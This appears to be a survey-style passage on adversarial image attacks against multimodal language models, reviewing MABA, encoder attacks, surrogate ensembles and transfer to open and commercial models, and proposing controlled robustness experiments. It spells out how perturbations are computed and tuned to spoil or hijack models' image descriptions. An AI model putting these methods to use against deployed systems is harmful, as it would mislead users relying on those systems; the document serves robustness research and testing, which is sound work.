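| Full set | CLIP, DINOv2, multimodal encoder | none |
| Without CLIP | DINOv2, multimodal encoder | more crops per step |
| Without DINOv2 | CLIP, multimodal encoder | more crops per step |
| Without the multimodal encoder | CLIP, DINOv2 | more crops per step |
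| CLIP only | CLIP | more crops per step |

The attack budget is better measured in time than in number of surrogates, because a large encoder can take several times as long to run as a small one. Adding crops is a convenient way to use any leftover time, and O-Attack's success rose from 71.7% with three crops to 81.4% with ten. All versions should use the same images, number of steps and optimisation method. The method should preferably be a strong one, since a weak one may gain little from any set of surrogates.

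The version without CLIP cannot use captions, because turning them into features requires CLIP's text encoder. The main comparison should therefore leave text out. The tester can then add captions, all written beforehand by the same model, to the versions that include CLIP and see how much they help.

The comparison should be run on open models whose encoders the tester knows, none of them related to a surrogate. One model should have an encoder that began as CLIP, and another should have an encoder built by its own developer, like Qwen2.5-VL's. If the eventual target may be encoder-free, the tester should also include an open encoder-free model. Results may well differ between these models. If the CLIP-only version matches the full set when given the same time, the mix helped only because it used more computation. If it catches up on the CLIP-based model but not on the others, differently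 trained surrogates matter for models unlike CLIP, and a tester facing an unknown encoder should use the full set.

Every version uses the same pairs of original and target images, so two versions can be compared by counting the pairs where one succeeded and the other failed. Suppose that, out of 1,000 pairs, the full set succeeds on 90 where the CLIP-only version fails, and fails on 50 where the CLIP-only version succeeds. That 4-point difference is unlikely to be chance. With 100 pairs and a split of 9 to 5, the difference is still 4 points but could easily be chance.

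The tester should choose a version before sending any images to the closed model. Trying all five on the closed model and reporting the best would use its answers to choose the attack, so the result would no longer be a pure transfer test. Plain M-Attack images, computed with the usual three CLIP encoders, are still useful to send alongside the chosen version because M-Attack has the most published results to compare against.

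## Attacking the link between image features and language

The attacks described so far all measure progress on features from the surrogates' encoders. But a perturbation may change those features in ways that barely affect the output of the target's adapter. Suppose an encoder produces two numbers for each patch, and the adapter multiplies the first by 3 and the second by 0.01. A perturbation that shifts the second number by 10 changes the encoder's output a lot, but the adapter's output by only 0.1. The model would probably still answer correctly, so the tester would not learn what happens when the language model receives wrong image vectors.

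*Chain of Attack* (2025) notes that most transfer attacks alter images using only visual features. In their USENIX study, Li and colleagues introduced the Modality Alignment Breaking Attack (MABA), which is also meant to disturb the link between image features and language.

### How far an encoder attack reaches

There is a good argument that attacking the encoder is enough. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, considered an adapter that consists of a single matrix W. If a perturbation changes the patch vectors by Δz, then

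‖Δz W‖ ≥ σ_min ‖Δz‖

where σ_min is the smallest singular value of W, the smallest factor by which W can stretch a vector. As long as σ_min is above zero, some of the change always gets through. But the guarantee can be weak. In the example above σ_min is 0.01, so a shift of 10 need only produce a shift of 0.1. It also concerns the size of the change and not its effect on the answer, and it does not cover adapters like the Q-Former, which are more than a single matrix.

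The encoder attack worked very well when the attacker had the target's own encoder. Mei and colleagues pushed the patch vectors of LLaVA-1.5-7B away from their original values within a budget of only 4/255. The model's score on CIDEr, which measures how closely the wording matches human captions, fell from 115.5 to 7.1. When they attacked CLIP's summary vector instead, the score fell only to 25.5. They explain that models like LLaVA use the patch vectors, so an attack on the summary vector affects the answer only indirectly. Testers can therefore reach the adapter more effectively by attacking the vectors it receives.

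Another option is to compute the attack through real adapters. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability in MLLMs via Dynamic Vision-Language Alignment Attack*, Gu, Gu and colleagues (2025) took gradients through whole open models and varied the link between image and text at every step. They picked a random spot in the image and increased the attention that the adapter paid to the patches around it. LLaVA's adapter has no attention, so for that model they did this inside the language model. The perturbation then had to work under many slightly different links.

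Gu and colleagues aimed to make the target answer "unknown". Between some BLIP-2 models, their attack's success rate exceeded 70%, compared with around 10% for a plain attack through the whole model. BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 share an image encoder, so a perturbation that fails to transfer between them must fail because of the adapter or the language model. This makes the results better evidence that the link matters than a comparison of models with different encoders could give, but less informative about targets with an unknown encoder. LLaVA's encoder takes larger images, and Gu and colleagues tested transfer to LLaVA models only from another LLaVA model.

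Li and colleagues describe MABA as the first method to build a surrogate adapter for a black-box model. The claim is fair if "build" means training one from scratch, but Gu and colleagues had already used the adapters of open models as surrogates.

### Suppressing the differences between patches

MABA is an untargeted attack. It lowers the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the altered image and a caption of the original image. Li and colleagues then add two components, one for the encoder and one for the adapter.

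The encoder component works on the patch vectors in CLIP's intermediate layers. At layer l these form a matrix z with one row for each of the n patches. MABA subtracts the average row from every row, which leaves the remainder

H = z − (1/n) 1 1ᵀ z

where 1 is a column of n ones. Li and colleagues call the average the direct component and the remainder the high-frequency component. The second name is a little misleading, because H contains every difference between patches, including broad ones such as the difference between sky and ground.

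Singular value decomposition then factors H as UΣVᵀ. The matrix Σ contains the singular values, which measure how strongly the patches vary along different directions. For example, four patches might have the vectors (8, 2), (2, 2), (5, 3) and (5, 1). Their average is (5, 2), so the remainders are (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The singular value is √18 (about 4.24) for the first number and √2 (about 1.41) for the second, so the patches vary most in their first number.

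MABA shrinks the largest singular values, which makes the patches more alike in the ways they differed most. It raises each singular value to the power 2.5 before adding them up. In the example, the first value is three times the second but contributes almost 16 times as much to the sum, so the attack concentrates on shrinking the first.

Li and colleagues chose this objective after examining older attacks. AttackVLM, AnyAttack and FOA-Attack all reduced the ten largest singular values relative to the rest in four encoders, and stronger attacks reduced them more. This is only a correlation, and the reduction could be a side effect of a successful attack. Li and colleagues tested this better on Qwen2.5-VL-7B by varying how many singular values MABA suppresses, starting from none. Suppressing 5% worked best, so some suppression helped on that model, but suppressing more weakened the attack.

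### Learning a stand-in for the adapter

The other component is a matrix A that Li and colleagues call a mutual-information-aware projector. Mutual information measures how much one variable tells us about another:

I(a, b) = average of log [ p(a, b) / ( p(a) p(b) ) ]

The average is over matching pairs of an image vector a and a caption vector b. The numerator p(a, b) is the probability density of seeing the two together, and p(a) and p(b) are their separate densities. Suppose half the images show birds, half show crocodiles, and each caption only names the animal. The caption then determines which of two equally likely animals is in the image, so the mutual information is one bit. If the captions were shuffled at random, it would be zero.

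Nobody knows these densities for CLIP vectors, so the method trains a scoring function m to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. The estimate is

(average of m over matching pairs) − log (average of eᵐ over mismatched pairs)

The estimate of mutual information is high when m scores matching pairs well above the others. This estimate is unreliable for long vectors, so the matrix A first reduces each vector from 768 numbers to 676. A's columns have length one and are at right angles to each other. Training adjusts A and m together to make the estimate as high as possible, using the same A for images and captions. MABA then keeps A fixed and measures the similarity between image and caption on the shortened vectors.

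Li and colleagues write one part of the final loss as something to maximise and the other as something to minimise. With both in the same direction, the attack looks for the δ that minimises

cos( Aᵀf(x + δ), Aᵀg(y) ) + λ · (1/|L|) · Σ_{l in L} Σ_{i = 1 to k} ( σᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ )^β

within the budget ε.

| Symbol | Meaning | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| x, δ, ε | original image, perturbation, perturbation budget | ε = 16/255 |
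| f, g | image and text encoders of the surrogate | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
| y | reference caption of the original image | from COCO |
| A | learned projection; Aᵀ is its transpose | 768 numbers to 676 |
| L, \|L\| | set of CLIP layers, and how many there are | layers 12 to 17, so 6 |
| σᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ | i-th largest singular value of H at layer l, for the altered image | recomputed at each step |
| k | number of singular values to suppress in each layer | 10 |
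| β | exponent that gives large singular values more weight | 2.5 |
| λ | weight of the suppression term | 0.36 |

### Results on open and commercial models

Li and colleagues altered 1,000 images from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with human captions. They ran 30 steps of 3/255 each and sent the results to seven open models, none of which uses the surrogate's encoder. GPT-4o, the judge model, compared each model's caption with the reference captions. Its average scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, were:

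| Target model | Clean | AttackVLM | AnyAttack | FOA-Attack | MABA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, trained further on COCO captions | 77.26 | 73.55 | 71.34 | 72.04 | 56.14 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 63.65 | 46.60 | 50.59 | 46.26 | 16.39 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 81.97 | 68.45 | 66.23 | 57.52 | 43.02 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 73.94 | 55.69 | 50.31 | 47.07 | 26.69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.47 | 62.26 | 55.47 | 47.20 | 26.88 |
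| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 79.56 | 61.29 | 56.41 | 43.81 | 29.85 |
| InternVL3-8B | 79.82 | 68.85 | 62.07 | 43.01 | 27.17 |

MABA did the most damage to every model, with scores 14 to 30 points below FOA-Attack's. It also lowered accuracy on questions about the images, for instance from 81.04% to 52.37% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

The commercial models held up somewhat better. The caption score fell from 84.49 to 42.13 on GPT-5, from 81.29 to 43.99 on Claude 4.5 and from 84.95 to 39.11 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are still large drops for images computed on a single CLIP model. Li and colleagues ran none of the older attacks on these three models, so the results do not show whether MABA's additions helped against them.

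They also use MABA to compare model sizes and training recipes, so it matters what the attack actually tests.

### The case for untargeted testing

A model can resist every attempt to make it describe a chosen image and still get the original image wrong. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, demonstrated this by running one encoder attack with both aims. They had access to each target's own encoder and allowed changes of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13/255. The success rates, in per cent, were:

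| Target model | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.2 | 93.7 |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41.2 | 99.8 |
| FastVLM-7B | 26.4 | 99.8 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0 | 93.0 |

Someone who ran only the targeted test would conclude that Phi-3.5-Vision was very robust. The untargeted result is more relevant to a developer who wants to know whether small image changes can spoil a model's answers. A targeted test is still needed to find out whether an attacker can control the answer, for example by making the model report a tank as an ambulance.

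MABA's comparison with older attacks is not quite fair. AttackVLM, AnyAttack and FOA-Attack were run as targeted attacks, but Li and colleagues scored them on how much of the original caption's meaning survived, which is what MABA was designed to reduce. In one example, the original image showed purple flowers in a white vase, and the older attacks' target was a man on a moped. Their images still led to captions about purple flowers in a vase, while MABA's led to one about a traditional costume. The older attacks therefore missed their own target and also failed to remove the original meaning.

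Giving AttackVLM the same aim as MABA would have been easy. Mei and colleagues did so by pushing the altered image's summary vector away from the original's instead of towards another image's. This badly damaged LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions.

The aim isn't the only difference between MABA and its competitors:

- MABA uses the reference captions, and the judge model later compares the answers with those same captions. The older attacks do not use them. Captions helped O-Attack a lot, so they could account for much of MABA's lead.
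- MABA includes a data augmentation method from DRA, an earlier untargeted attack on models that match images with text.
- Thirty steps, a tenth of the common setting, may have been too few for FOA-Attack.
- One difference favours the competition. AnyAttack and FOA-Attack used three CLIP encoders, and MABA only one.

The appendix has a fairer comparison, against other untargeted attacks that use captions, though on a different task. Li and colleagues tested whether altered COCO images still matched their captions in ALBEF and TCL, two models for image and text search. MABA spoiled 64.3% of the correct matches on ALBEF, averaged over both search directions, compared with 57.8% for SA-AET, the best of the others, and 52.0% for DRA. On TCL the figures were 61.4%, 55.0% and 46.3%. So MABA seems to improve on other untargeted attacks, including the one that supplied its augmentation.

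An untargeted aim is not enough for good transfer either. When Mei and colleagues computed their patch attack on ordinary CLIP and raised the budget to 16/255, Qwen-VL's CIDEr score fell only from 138.5 to 131.2. Something besides this aim probably contributes to MABA's results, but Li and colleagues never remove only the projection, so we cannot tell from their experiments whether the projection is responsible.

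### Does the projection resemble a real adapter?

MABA's projection has few structural similarities to InternVL3's adapter. Unlike the adapter, it is a single matrix that shortens one summary vector for the whole image, and it was trained without a language model.

Maximising mutual information does not single out an adapter either, because any reversible transformation of the image vectors leaves their mutual information with the captions unchanged. Two adapters could therefore preserve exactly the same information while one magnifies a perturbation and the other shrinks it. A projection also cannot add shared information. At best, A discards the 92 of CLIP's 768 directions whose removal loses the least of it.

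Li and colleagues offer some evidence for the projection. They measured mutual information between images and captions in CLIP, EVA-G and SigLIP, and found that MABA reduced it more than the older attacks did. But these models are matched pairs of image and text encoders, the kind of model MABA was computed on, and one of them is the surrogate. None contains the adapter of a multimodal model. The result shows that MABA disrupts the match between images and captions, which its loss is designed to do.

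They also argue that mutual information must simulate the alignment of commercial models to some extent, because MABA still works on them. The attack's success in changing the final answer cannot show this, since a perturbation that changes the encoder's output enough will spoil the answer whatever the adapter does. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the transfer results of Zhao and colleagues, who computed their images on pretrained encoders.

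Transfer can improve greatly without a surrogate adapter. Mei and colleagues repeated their attack, replacing only the surrogate encoder, ordinary CLIP, with FARE, a version of CLIP that its developers had trained to resist adversarial images. MiniGPT-4's CIDEr score, 96.7 on clean images, fell to 8.9 with FARE, compared with 55.2 with ordinary CLIP. Qwen-VL's score fell to 101.4 with FARE, compared with 131.2 with ordinary CLIP.

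Li and colleagues trained the projection on the COCO test split, from which they also drew the 1,000 test images, and they do not mention excluding those images. For the search experiments, they state that training used the same image and caption pairs as the test. A real attacker could do this too, knowing their own images and being able to write captions for them. But A has about half a million entries and was trained for 100 rounds, so it may have adapted to these particular images. The results therefore do not show that one projection would work as a general surrogate adapter for new images.

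### Controls that would settle it

A tester could answer most of these questions by changing one part of MABA at a time:

| Version of MABA | What the comparison with the original tests |
|---|---|
| No projection | Whether A contributes anything |
| Random projection to 676 numbers | Whether it matters which directions A keeps |
| Projection trained on shuffled captions | Whether A depends on the real match between images and captions |
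| Projection trained on other images | Whether A works for images it was not fitted to |
| Captions written by an open model | Whether the attack needs the judge's reference captions |
| Adapter from an open model outside the target's family | Whether the learned stand-in does as well as a real adapter |

The random projection is particularly important because A discards so little. Dropping 92 of 768 directions at random would typically change the cosine between two vectors by only about 0.01. If several random projections also lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score to about 27, training A would have achieved nothing on that model. If they lowered it clearly less, that would show that the choice of directions matters, although A could still be removing directions peculiar to CLIP rather than imitating an adapter.

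Using a real adapter takes more work because its input has to come from its own encoder. The tester has to take both from the same open model and add them to the surrogates as a pair. MPCAttack, from Li, Xu and colleagues, already uses InternVL3-1B's encoder, so running it with and without that model's adapter would show whether the adapter itself improves the attack.

On open target models, the tester can also directly measure how closely the projection resembles the adapter. For each altered image, the tester records how far the real adapter's output and Aᵀf(x) have each moved from their original values. If the projection imitates the adapter, images that move one a lot should tend to move the other a lot. CLIP's unprojected vector will probably show some of the same pattern, so it serves as the baseline. The projection has to predict the adapter's movements better than that vector does,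 on images not used to train the projection and for adapters of more than one design.

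## Comparing training recipes under the same attack

When the attack stays the same and only the target model changes, differences in the results should come from the targets. Li and colleagues used MABA to send the same altered COCO images to several sizes and versions of each model family. They report that a larger visual encoder makes a model more robust, but a larger language model hardly helps. They also report that models with more trained modules are more robust, as are specialised models compared with general ones.

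The evidence for these findings is uneven. Li and colleagues used already released models, and two such models usually differ in more than one way.

### Language-model size and encoder size

The comparison of language-model sizes is the cleanest, because every size of Qwen2.5-VL uses the same encoder design, with about 600 million parameters, while the language model grows from 3 billion to 72 billion. Under MABA, the smallest and largest versions got similar caption scores. Li and colleagues' explanation is that a language model reasons faithfully from whatever image vectors it receives, so a better one does not repair bad vectors.

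They tested this only on captioning, though. Writing one short sentence gives a large language model little chance to use its extra ability. It might do better on questions that let it check one part of the picture against another.

The result on encoder size comes from InternVL3, which has two encoders:

| Models | Visual encoder | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-1B, 2B, 8B, 14B | 304 million parameters | 0.5 to 14 billion |
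| InternVL3-38B, 78B | 6 billion parameters | 32 and 72 billion |

The two largest models were clearly more robust than the other four. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these models also have larger language models, but attribute most of the improvement to the encoder because that had made little difference elsewhere. This is a fair argument, since a 24-fold increase in language-model size barely improved Qwen2.5-VL's robustness. It would be odd if going from 14 to 32 billion parameters greatly improved InternVL3's.

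With the language model ruled out, the difference could come from the encoder's size or from the larger encoder being less like the surrogate. MABA computed its images on CLIP ViT-L/14, whose image encoder has roughly 300 million parameters, about as many as InternVL3's smaller one. In discussing MiniGPT-4, Li and colleagues argue that MABA works better on encoders built like the surrogate. If that explains the difference here, InternVL3-78B might do no better than InternVL3-8B against images computed on a much larger surrogate.

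Encoder size also predicts little across families. LLaVA-OneVision, MiniCPM-o and Phi-4-Multimodal all started from the same 400-million-parameter SigLIP encoder, and their caption scores under MABA were 43, 30 and 27. MiniGPT-4's encoder has a billion parameters, and its score of 16 was the lowest. So the encoder-size finding is plausible, but it is based on only two encoders in one family.

### More trained modules, or practice at the test?

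Li and colleagues compared three BLIP-2 models, with different language models, before and after fine-tuning on COCO captions. Only the Q-Former had been trained before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning trained the encoder as well. All three fine-tuned versions were much more robust than the originals, and slightly better on clean images. Li and colleagues conclude that robustness tends to improve as developers train more of the model.

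Fine-tuning also taught the models to caption COCO photographs, the task they were tested on. The encoder's training and the models' practice at the task changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

The scoring makes this worse, because Li and colleagues based the before-and-after comparison on measures of how closely the wording matches human captions. One of them, BLEU-1, is roughly the share of words in an answer that also occur in the reference captions. A model trained on COCO captions has learned their style, so it will get some words right even when it has the scene wrong. BLEU-1 evidently doesn't reflect much of the damage from the attack. Under MABA, the fine-tuned BLIP-2 with the 6.7-billion-parameter language model kept 86% of its BLEU-1 score but 73% of its score from the judge model, which scores meaning. MiniGPT-4 kept 67% of its BLEU-1 score and 26% of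 its judge score.

The comparison between InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 has a similar problem. Both models have the same encoder and the same 13-billion-parameter language model, but InstructBLIP's developers trained the whole Q-Former, while MiniGPT-4's trained only one linear layer. InstructBLIP did better both with and without the attack. However, Li and colleagues asked MiniGPT-4 for a detailed description of each image and InstructBLIP for one short sentence. COCO's reference captions are short, so MiniGPT-4's longer answers were at a disadvantage even without an attack.

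The number of trained modules does not predict robustness across families either. Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3, MiniCPM-o and Phi-4-Multimodal scored between 27 and 30, although their developers trained all three modules. The fine-tuned BLIP-2 scored 56 with its language model still frozen. BLIP-2 became more robust at captioning COCO images after fine-tuning on COCO, whichever of three language models it used, so the fine-tuning did cause the improvement. It is still unclear whether training the encoder contributed.

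### Specialists and generalists

Li and colleagues also use the fine-tuned BLIP-2 to suggest that a model becomes robust at a task by concentrating on it and loses some robustness when it learns many abilities, much as a network can forget old knowledge when it learns something new. They add that specialising makes BLIP-2 worse at other tasks, but their question-answering test can't confirm this because they ran it on the version from before COCO fine-tuning.

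Their other example is LLaVA-OneVision, the most robust of the newer models on both captions and questions. They attribute this to its focus on single images, but elsewhere they list it among the models whose training added sets of images and video. Without LLaVA-OneVision, the case for specialists rests only on a fine-tuned captioner, whose robustness may come from its trained encoder.

The question-answering results also show how much the verdict depends on the way one compares models with different clean scores. The accuracies below are in per cent, and the last two columns are calculated from the first two:

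| Target model | Clean | MABA | Points lost | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 81.5 | 60.2 | 21.3 | 74% |
| BLIP-2, before COCO fine-tuning | 57.9 | 40.4 | 17.5 | 70% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 76.1 | 52.4 | 23.7 | 69% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 80.2 | 54.9 | 25.3 | 68% |
| InternVL3-8B | 79.5 | 54.2 | 25.4 | 68% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 48.0 | 31.3 | 16.7 | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.0 | 52.4 | 28.7 | 65% |

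MiniGPT-4 had the lowest accuracy under attack, but it lost the fewest points because it already got more than half of the questions wrong on clean images. Ranking by points lost would therefore make it the most robust of the seven models. By the share of clean accuracy kept, it is close to the bottom, though all the models except LLaVA-OneVision are within about five percentage points of each other. The scoring also wasn't quite the same for every model. A judge model marked the answers of BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, while the other five had to match human answers under the benchmark's official rule.

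### How far the encoder decides the outcome

If language-model size hardly matters, an attack's success may depend mostly on the encoder. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) gave the attacker the weights of LLaVA-1.5-7B, so the perturbation could exploit the encoder, the adapter and the language model. They still found that the damage passes mainly through the encoder.

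Their most persuasive evidence comes from training the adapter and language model on perturbed images. This made the model worse on both clean and perturbed images when it used an ordinary CLIP encoder. When the encoder had already been trained to resist perturbations, the same procedure helped, but only by 1.9 CIDEr points on captions and 4.3% on questions. Training the model around a better encoder of this kind had brought gains of 28 points and 11.7% over earlier robust encoders that developers swap into a finished model. The two sets of gains have different baselines, so their ratio means little, but most of the improvement clearly came before the adapter and language model saw any perturbed images.

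Malik and colleagues also point out that randomly changing the image just before it enters the model can undo much of the damage. This is weaker evidence about the encoder, because such changes disturb the perturbation before it reaches any part of the model and so would help no matter which part it exploits.

Vulnerability to an attacker who has the model's weights also differs from vulnerability to transfer attacks. An older study, *Typography Leads Semantic Diversifying* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), tested transfer directly. It computed attack images using two whole models, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5, as surrogates and sent them to 13 other models, separating targets that shared the surrogate's type of encoder from those that did not. In its survey of models at the time, developers mostly used one of two encoder types, so an attacker who picked a surrogate at random had a good chance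 of matching the target's.

The choice of models helps separate the effect of the encoder from that of the language model. Both surrogates use the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, and the 13 targets include Vicuna models with each type of encoder. If the language model determines how well the attack transfers, images computed on InstructBLIP should work well against LLaVA models that use Vicuna. They should work better against BLIP-2, which uses other language models, if the encoder determines transfer instead.

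The same choice makes the encoder's effect hard to separate from the adapter's, because all the BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP targets use a Q-Former and none of the LLaVA targets does. Gu and colleagues' tests on BLIP-2 models also suggest that sharing an encoder is not enough by itself for an attack to transfer.

A target's encoder is therefore the most useful single thing to know about it, and the size of its language model is probably the least useful. But Cheng and colleagues' assumption that a surrogate's encoder will probably match the target's is now outdated. The seven open models in Li and colleagues' main test use four kinds of encoder, and none of them uses the surrogate's.

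### Sorting O-Attack's targets by recipe

Nie and colleagues tested O-Attack on 24 recent models, which looks like a good opportunity to compare recipes. Their study does not document how the targets were trained, but developers describe some of them. Sorting a few by those descriptions gives this, with targeted success rates in per cent:

| Target model | Documented recipe | O-Attack | M-Attack |
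|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6, 7B | CLIP encoder; all modules trained | 95.5 | 73.9 |
| InternVL 3.5, 8B | Separate encoder; text and images mixed from pre-training on | 90.4 | 61.0 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 11B | Separate encoder, trained further; language model frozen | 88.4 | 57.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Early fusion, with a separate encoder | 80.5 | 55.8 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | SigLIP encoder, frozen | 71.4 | 26.6 |
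| GPT-5.4 | Undisclosed | 77.2 | 29.1 |
| Seed 2.0 Lite | Unclear | 49.2 | 12.6 |

"Early fusion" is Meta's term for feeding text and image tokens into one network and training on both together from the start of pre-training. Llama 4 uses early fusion but still has a separate encoder. Meta's announcement says this encoder is based on MetaCLIP, Meta's own version of CLIP, and was trained separately alongside a frozen Llama model. It is therefore related to the CLIP encoders that O-Attack uses as surrogates, so the 80.5% result for Llama 4 is not evidence that the attack works on encoder-free models. The same caution applies to Nie and colleagues' claim that O-Attack remains effective on native multimodal models.

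O-Attack had some success against every documented recipe in the table. It succeeded less often against Gemma 3, whose encoder was frozen, than against any of the four recipes in which developers trained the encoder further, so training more modules does not always make a model harder to attack.

Gemma 3 is the only model in the table with a documented frozen encoder, but it also differs from the others in size, data, image resolution and much else, so these results don't show that freezing the encoder helps. Gemma 3's advantage also varies with the attack. M-Attack's success rate was about 29 percentage points higher on Llama 4 than on Gemma 3, while O-Attack's was 9 points higher.

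How Nie and colleagues ran the models could also affect the results. They ran seven of the 24 on their own machines and reached the other 17 through a commercial service. O-Attack's average success rate was 87% on the locally run models and 77% on the others. The locally run models are all fairly small, which might explain the gap, but a service could also resize or compress the image before the model receives it.

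Seed 2.0's 49.2% is the lowest attack success rate in the study, but some of its answers suggest a reason other than its training. Given a toy fire engine altered to look like geese on water, it described a goose with an American flag for a wing, in front of a fire-truck-themed play structure. In other cases it called the picture "distorted" or "surreal". An answer that mixes the two images can fall short of the threshold for a targeted success without correctly describing the original, so Seed 2.0 wasn't necessarily right about the images where the attack failed.

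### Comparisons nobody seems to have made

A controlled comparison needs two models that differ in only one part of the training recipe. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published transfer test of this kind for the newer recipes.

**Native training.** InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B are the closest available pair for studying native training. Both use a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 language model, but only InternVL3 mixed text and images from pre-training onward. Which model looks more robust depends on the attack. In Li and colleagues' captioning test, InternVL3-8B scored more than six points higher under AttackVLM and AnyAttack but about four points lower under FOA-Attack, and the two were level under MABA. The models also differ in their encoders and training data, so these results don't isolate the effect of native training.

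**Encoder-free models.** Chen and colleagues have already trained models with and without a pretrained encoder on the same data and with the same settings, which is the expensive part of this comparison. They compared how well the models learn but did not attack them. The Gemma 4 family is a poor substitute because its encoder-free model also differs in size from the family's other models.

Some multimodal models also learn to generate images, which might affect their robustness, because a network that has to reproduce an image must keep fine detail, and a perturbation consists of fine detail. Testing this would require two versions of one model, only one of which learned to generate images.

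**Reinforcement-trained models.** The last stage of training a reasoning model is often reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training favours those that score well. Li, Xu and colleagues attacked one such model, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, but not the version from before reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues varied how long two commercial models reason before answering, but not how the models were trained.

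### A design that changes one factor at a time

The existing findings suggest two small experiments that would settle most of what Li and colleagues left open.

The first separates encoder size from language-model size. InternVL3 pairs its small encoder with small language models and its large encoder with large ones. A tester would train the missing combinations too, using the two InternVL3 encoders with language models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. All four versions get a new adapter, the same data and the same number of training steps. Suppose the caption scores under attack were:

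| | 7B language model | 32B language model |
|---|---|---|
| 304M encoder | 27 | 29 |
| 6B encoder | 41 | 42 |

These invented numbers would support Li and colleagues, because changing the encoder adds about 14 points and changing the language model adds one or two. If the top right score were 40 and the bottom left 28, the difference would come mainly from the language model instead.

The second experiment separates trained modules from practice at the task. It starts from BLIP-2 and uses the fact that the VQAv2 question set is about COCO photographs, so a tester can change the task and keep the pictures. Four versions are enough:

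| | Fine-tuned on captions | Fine-tuned on questions |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder frozen | version A | version B |
| Encoder trained | version C | version D |

In every version, the Q-Former is trained and the language model stays frozen. The tester attacks all four versions on both captions and questions, using photographs that none of them saw in training. If training the encoder makes a model more robust, C should beat A and D should beat B on both tasks. If practice on a task makes a model more robust on that task, A and C should do best on captions, and B and D on questions. Both could be true, and the experiment would show how much each contributes.

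The newer recipes call for matched pairs:

| Factor | The two versions | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Order of training | Text first and images later, or both mixed throughout | Starting weights, total data, number of steps |
| Separate encoder | With a pretrained encoder, or without one | Data and training settings, as in Chen and colleagues' pairs |
| Image generation | Training loss on text only, or on text and images | Architecture, images and text |
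| Reinforcement learning | Further ordinary training, or reinforcement learning | Starting checkpoint, questions, computing time |

The last row gives the comparison model some further training as well. Otherwise, a difference could come from more training of any kind.

Versions trained for the same time will often have different clean scores, which can make comparisons between them misleading, as the question-answering results above show. The tester can save checkpoints of each version during training and compare those with similar clean scores. If one version ends at 80 on clean images and the other at 74, an earlier checkpoint of the better one will score near 74. Comparing that checkpoint with the other version's final one removes the difference in clean performance, but the earlier checkpoint has had less training, so it is worth reporting the comparison at equal training time too.

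Equal clean scores can still hide a difference in how many points a model gets without seeing the right picture at all. A COCO-trained captioner collects some of these through style. The tester can measure them by showing the model an unrelated photograph and marking its answer against the original's captions. Call this score the floor. The share of real visual performance that survives an attack is then

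(attacked score − floor) / (clean score − floor)

Suppose two models both score 80 on clean images. The first falls to 40 under attack and has a floor of 10, so it keeps 30 of its 70 points above the floor, or 43%. The second falls to 50 but has a floor of 30, so it keeps 20 of 50 points, or 40%. The second model is therefore slightly less robust, even though it scores ten points higher under attack.

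All versions should receive the same altered images, at the same resolution and with the same prompt. The images should come from more than one set of surrogates, because a version may do well only because it is unlike the surrogates used. In the encoder-size experiment, the tester can compute one set of images on a CLIP encoder with about 300 million parameters and another on a CLIP encoder several times larger. If the 6-billion-parameter encoder holds up better against both sets, size (or something that comes with it) is a reasonable explanation. If its advantage disappears with the larger surrogate, it did better in the original test because it was unlike the smaller surrogate.

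Finally, each version needs training more than once, with a different random starting point for the adapter and a different data order each time. With a thousand test images, the tester can score one trained model precisely, but can't tell how much that score would change if the developer trained the model again. With three runs of each version, the tester can see whether the gap between recipes is larger than the gap between repeats of the same recipe. Repeating the training takes a lot of compute at the sizes in the first experiment, so it makes sense to run the BLIP-2 experiment first. That experiment updates only the Q-Former and, in two versions, the encoder, and it addresses the two findings whose causes are hardest to tell apart.

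## Choosing tasks that cover newer abilities

Most results so far come from asking a model to describe an image in a sentence or two. Such a caption names the main object and perhaps its setting. If an attack made the model read the total on a receipt as 78 instead of 18, "A receipt on a wooden table" would still be a correct caption. People now use these models to read documents, compare photographs, follow videos and operate websites, and a caption test may not predict whether an altered image would disrupt these tasks.

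### Questions instead of captions

In their MABA study, Li and colleagues used the same 1,000 altered photographs for captions and for 5,162 questions from VQAv2. Averaged over their open models, accuracy in per cent was:

| Attack | Yes/no | Counting | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.74 | 58.33 | 67.07 |
| AttackVLM | 76.05 | 44.44 | 52.67 |
| AnyAttack | 75.10 | 43.90 | 51.26 |
| FOA-Attack | 73.46 | 41.77 | 45.65 |
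| MABA | 68.73 | 35.05 | 37.60 |

Yes/no questions look the most robust. Under MABA, accuracy on them stayed at 83% of its clean level, compared with 60% for counting and 56% for other questions. Li and colleagues suggest that yes/no questions hold up better because it is hard to reverse the meaning of a prominent object completely, and that counting suffers because it depends on fine detail.

Guessing could explain the gap equally well. Random guessing gets half of all yes/no questions right, so an accuracy of 82.74% is about 33 points better than guessing. Under MABA this margin fell to about 19 points, or 57% of its original size, which is close to the figures for the other question types. The figures are also close under the older attacks. Under FOA-Attack, yes/no questions kept 72% of their margin, while counting questions kept 72% of their accuracy and the rest kept 68%.

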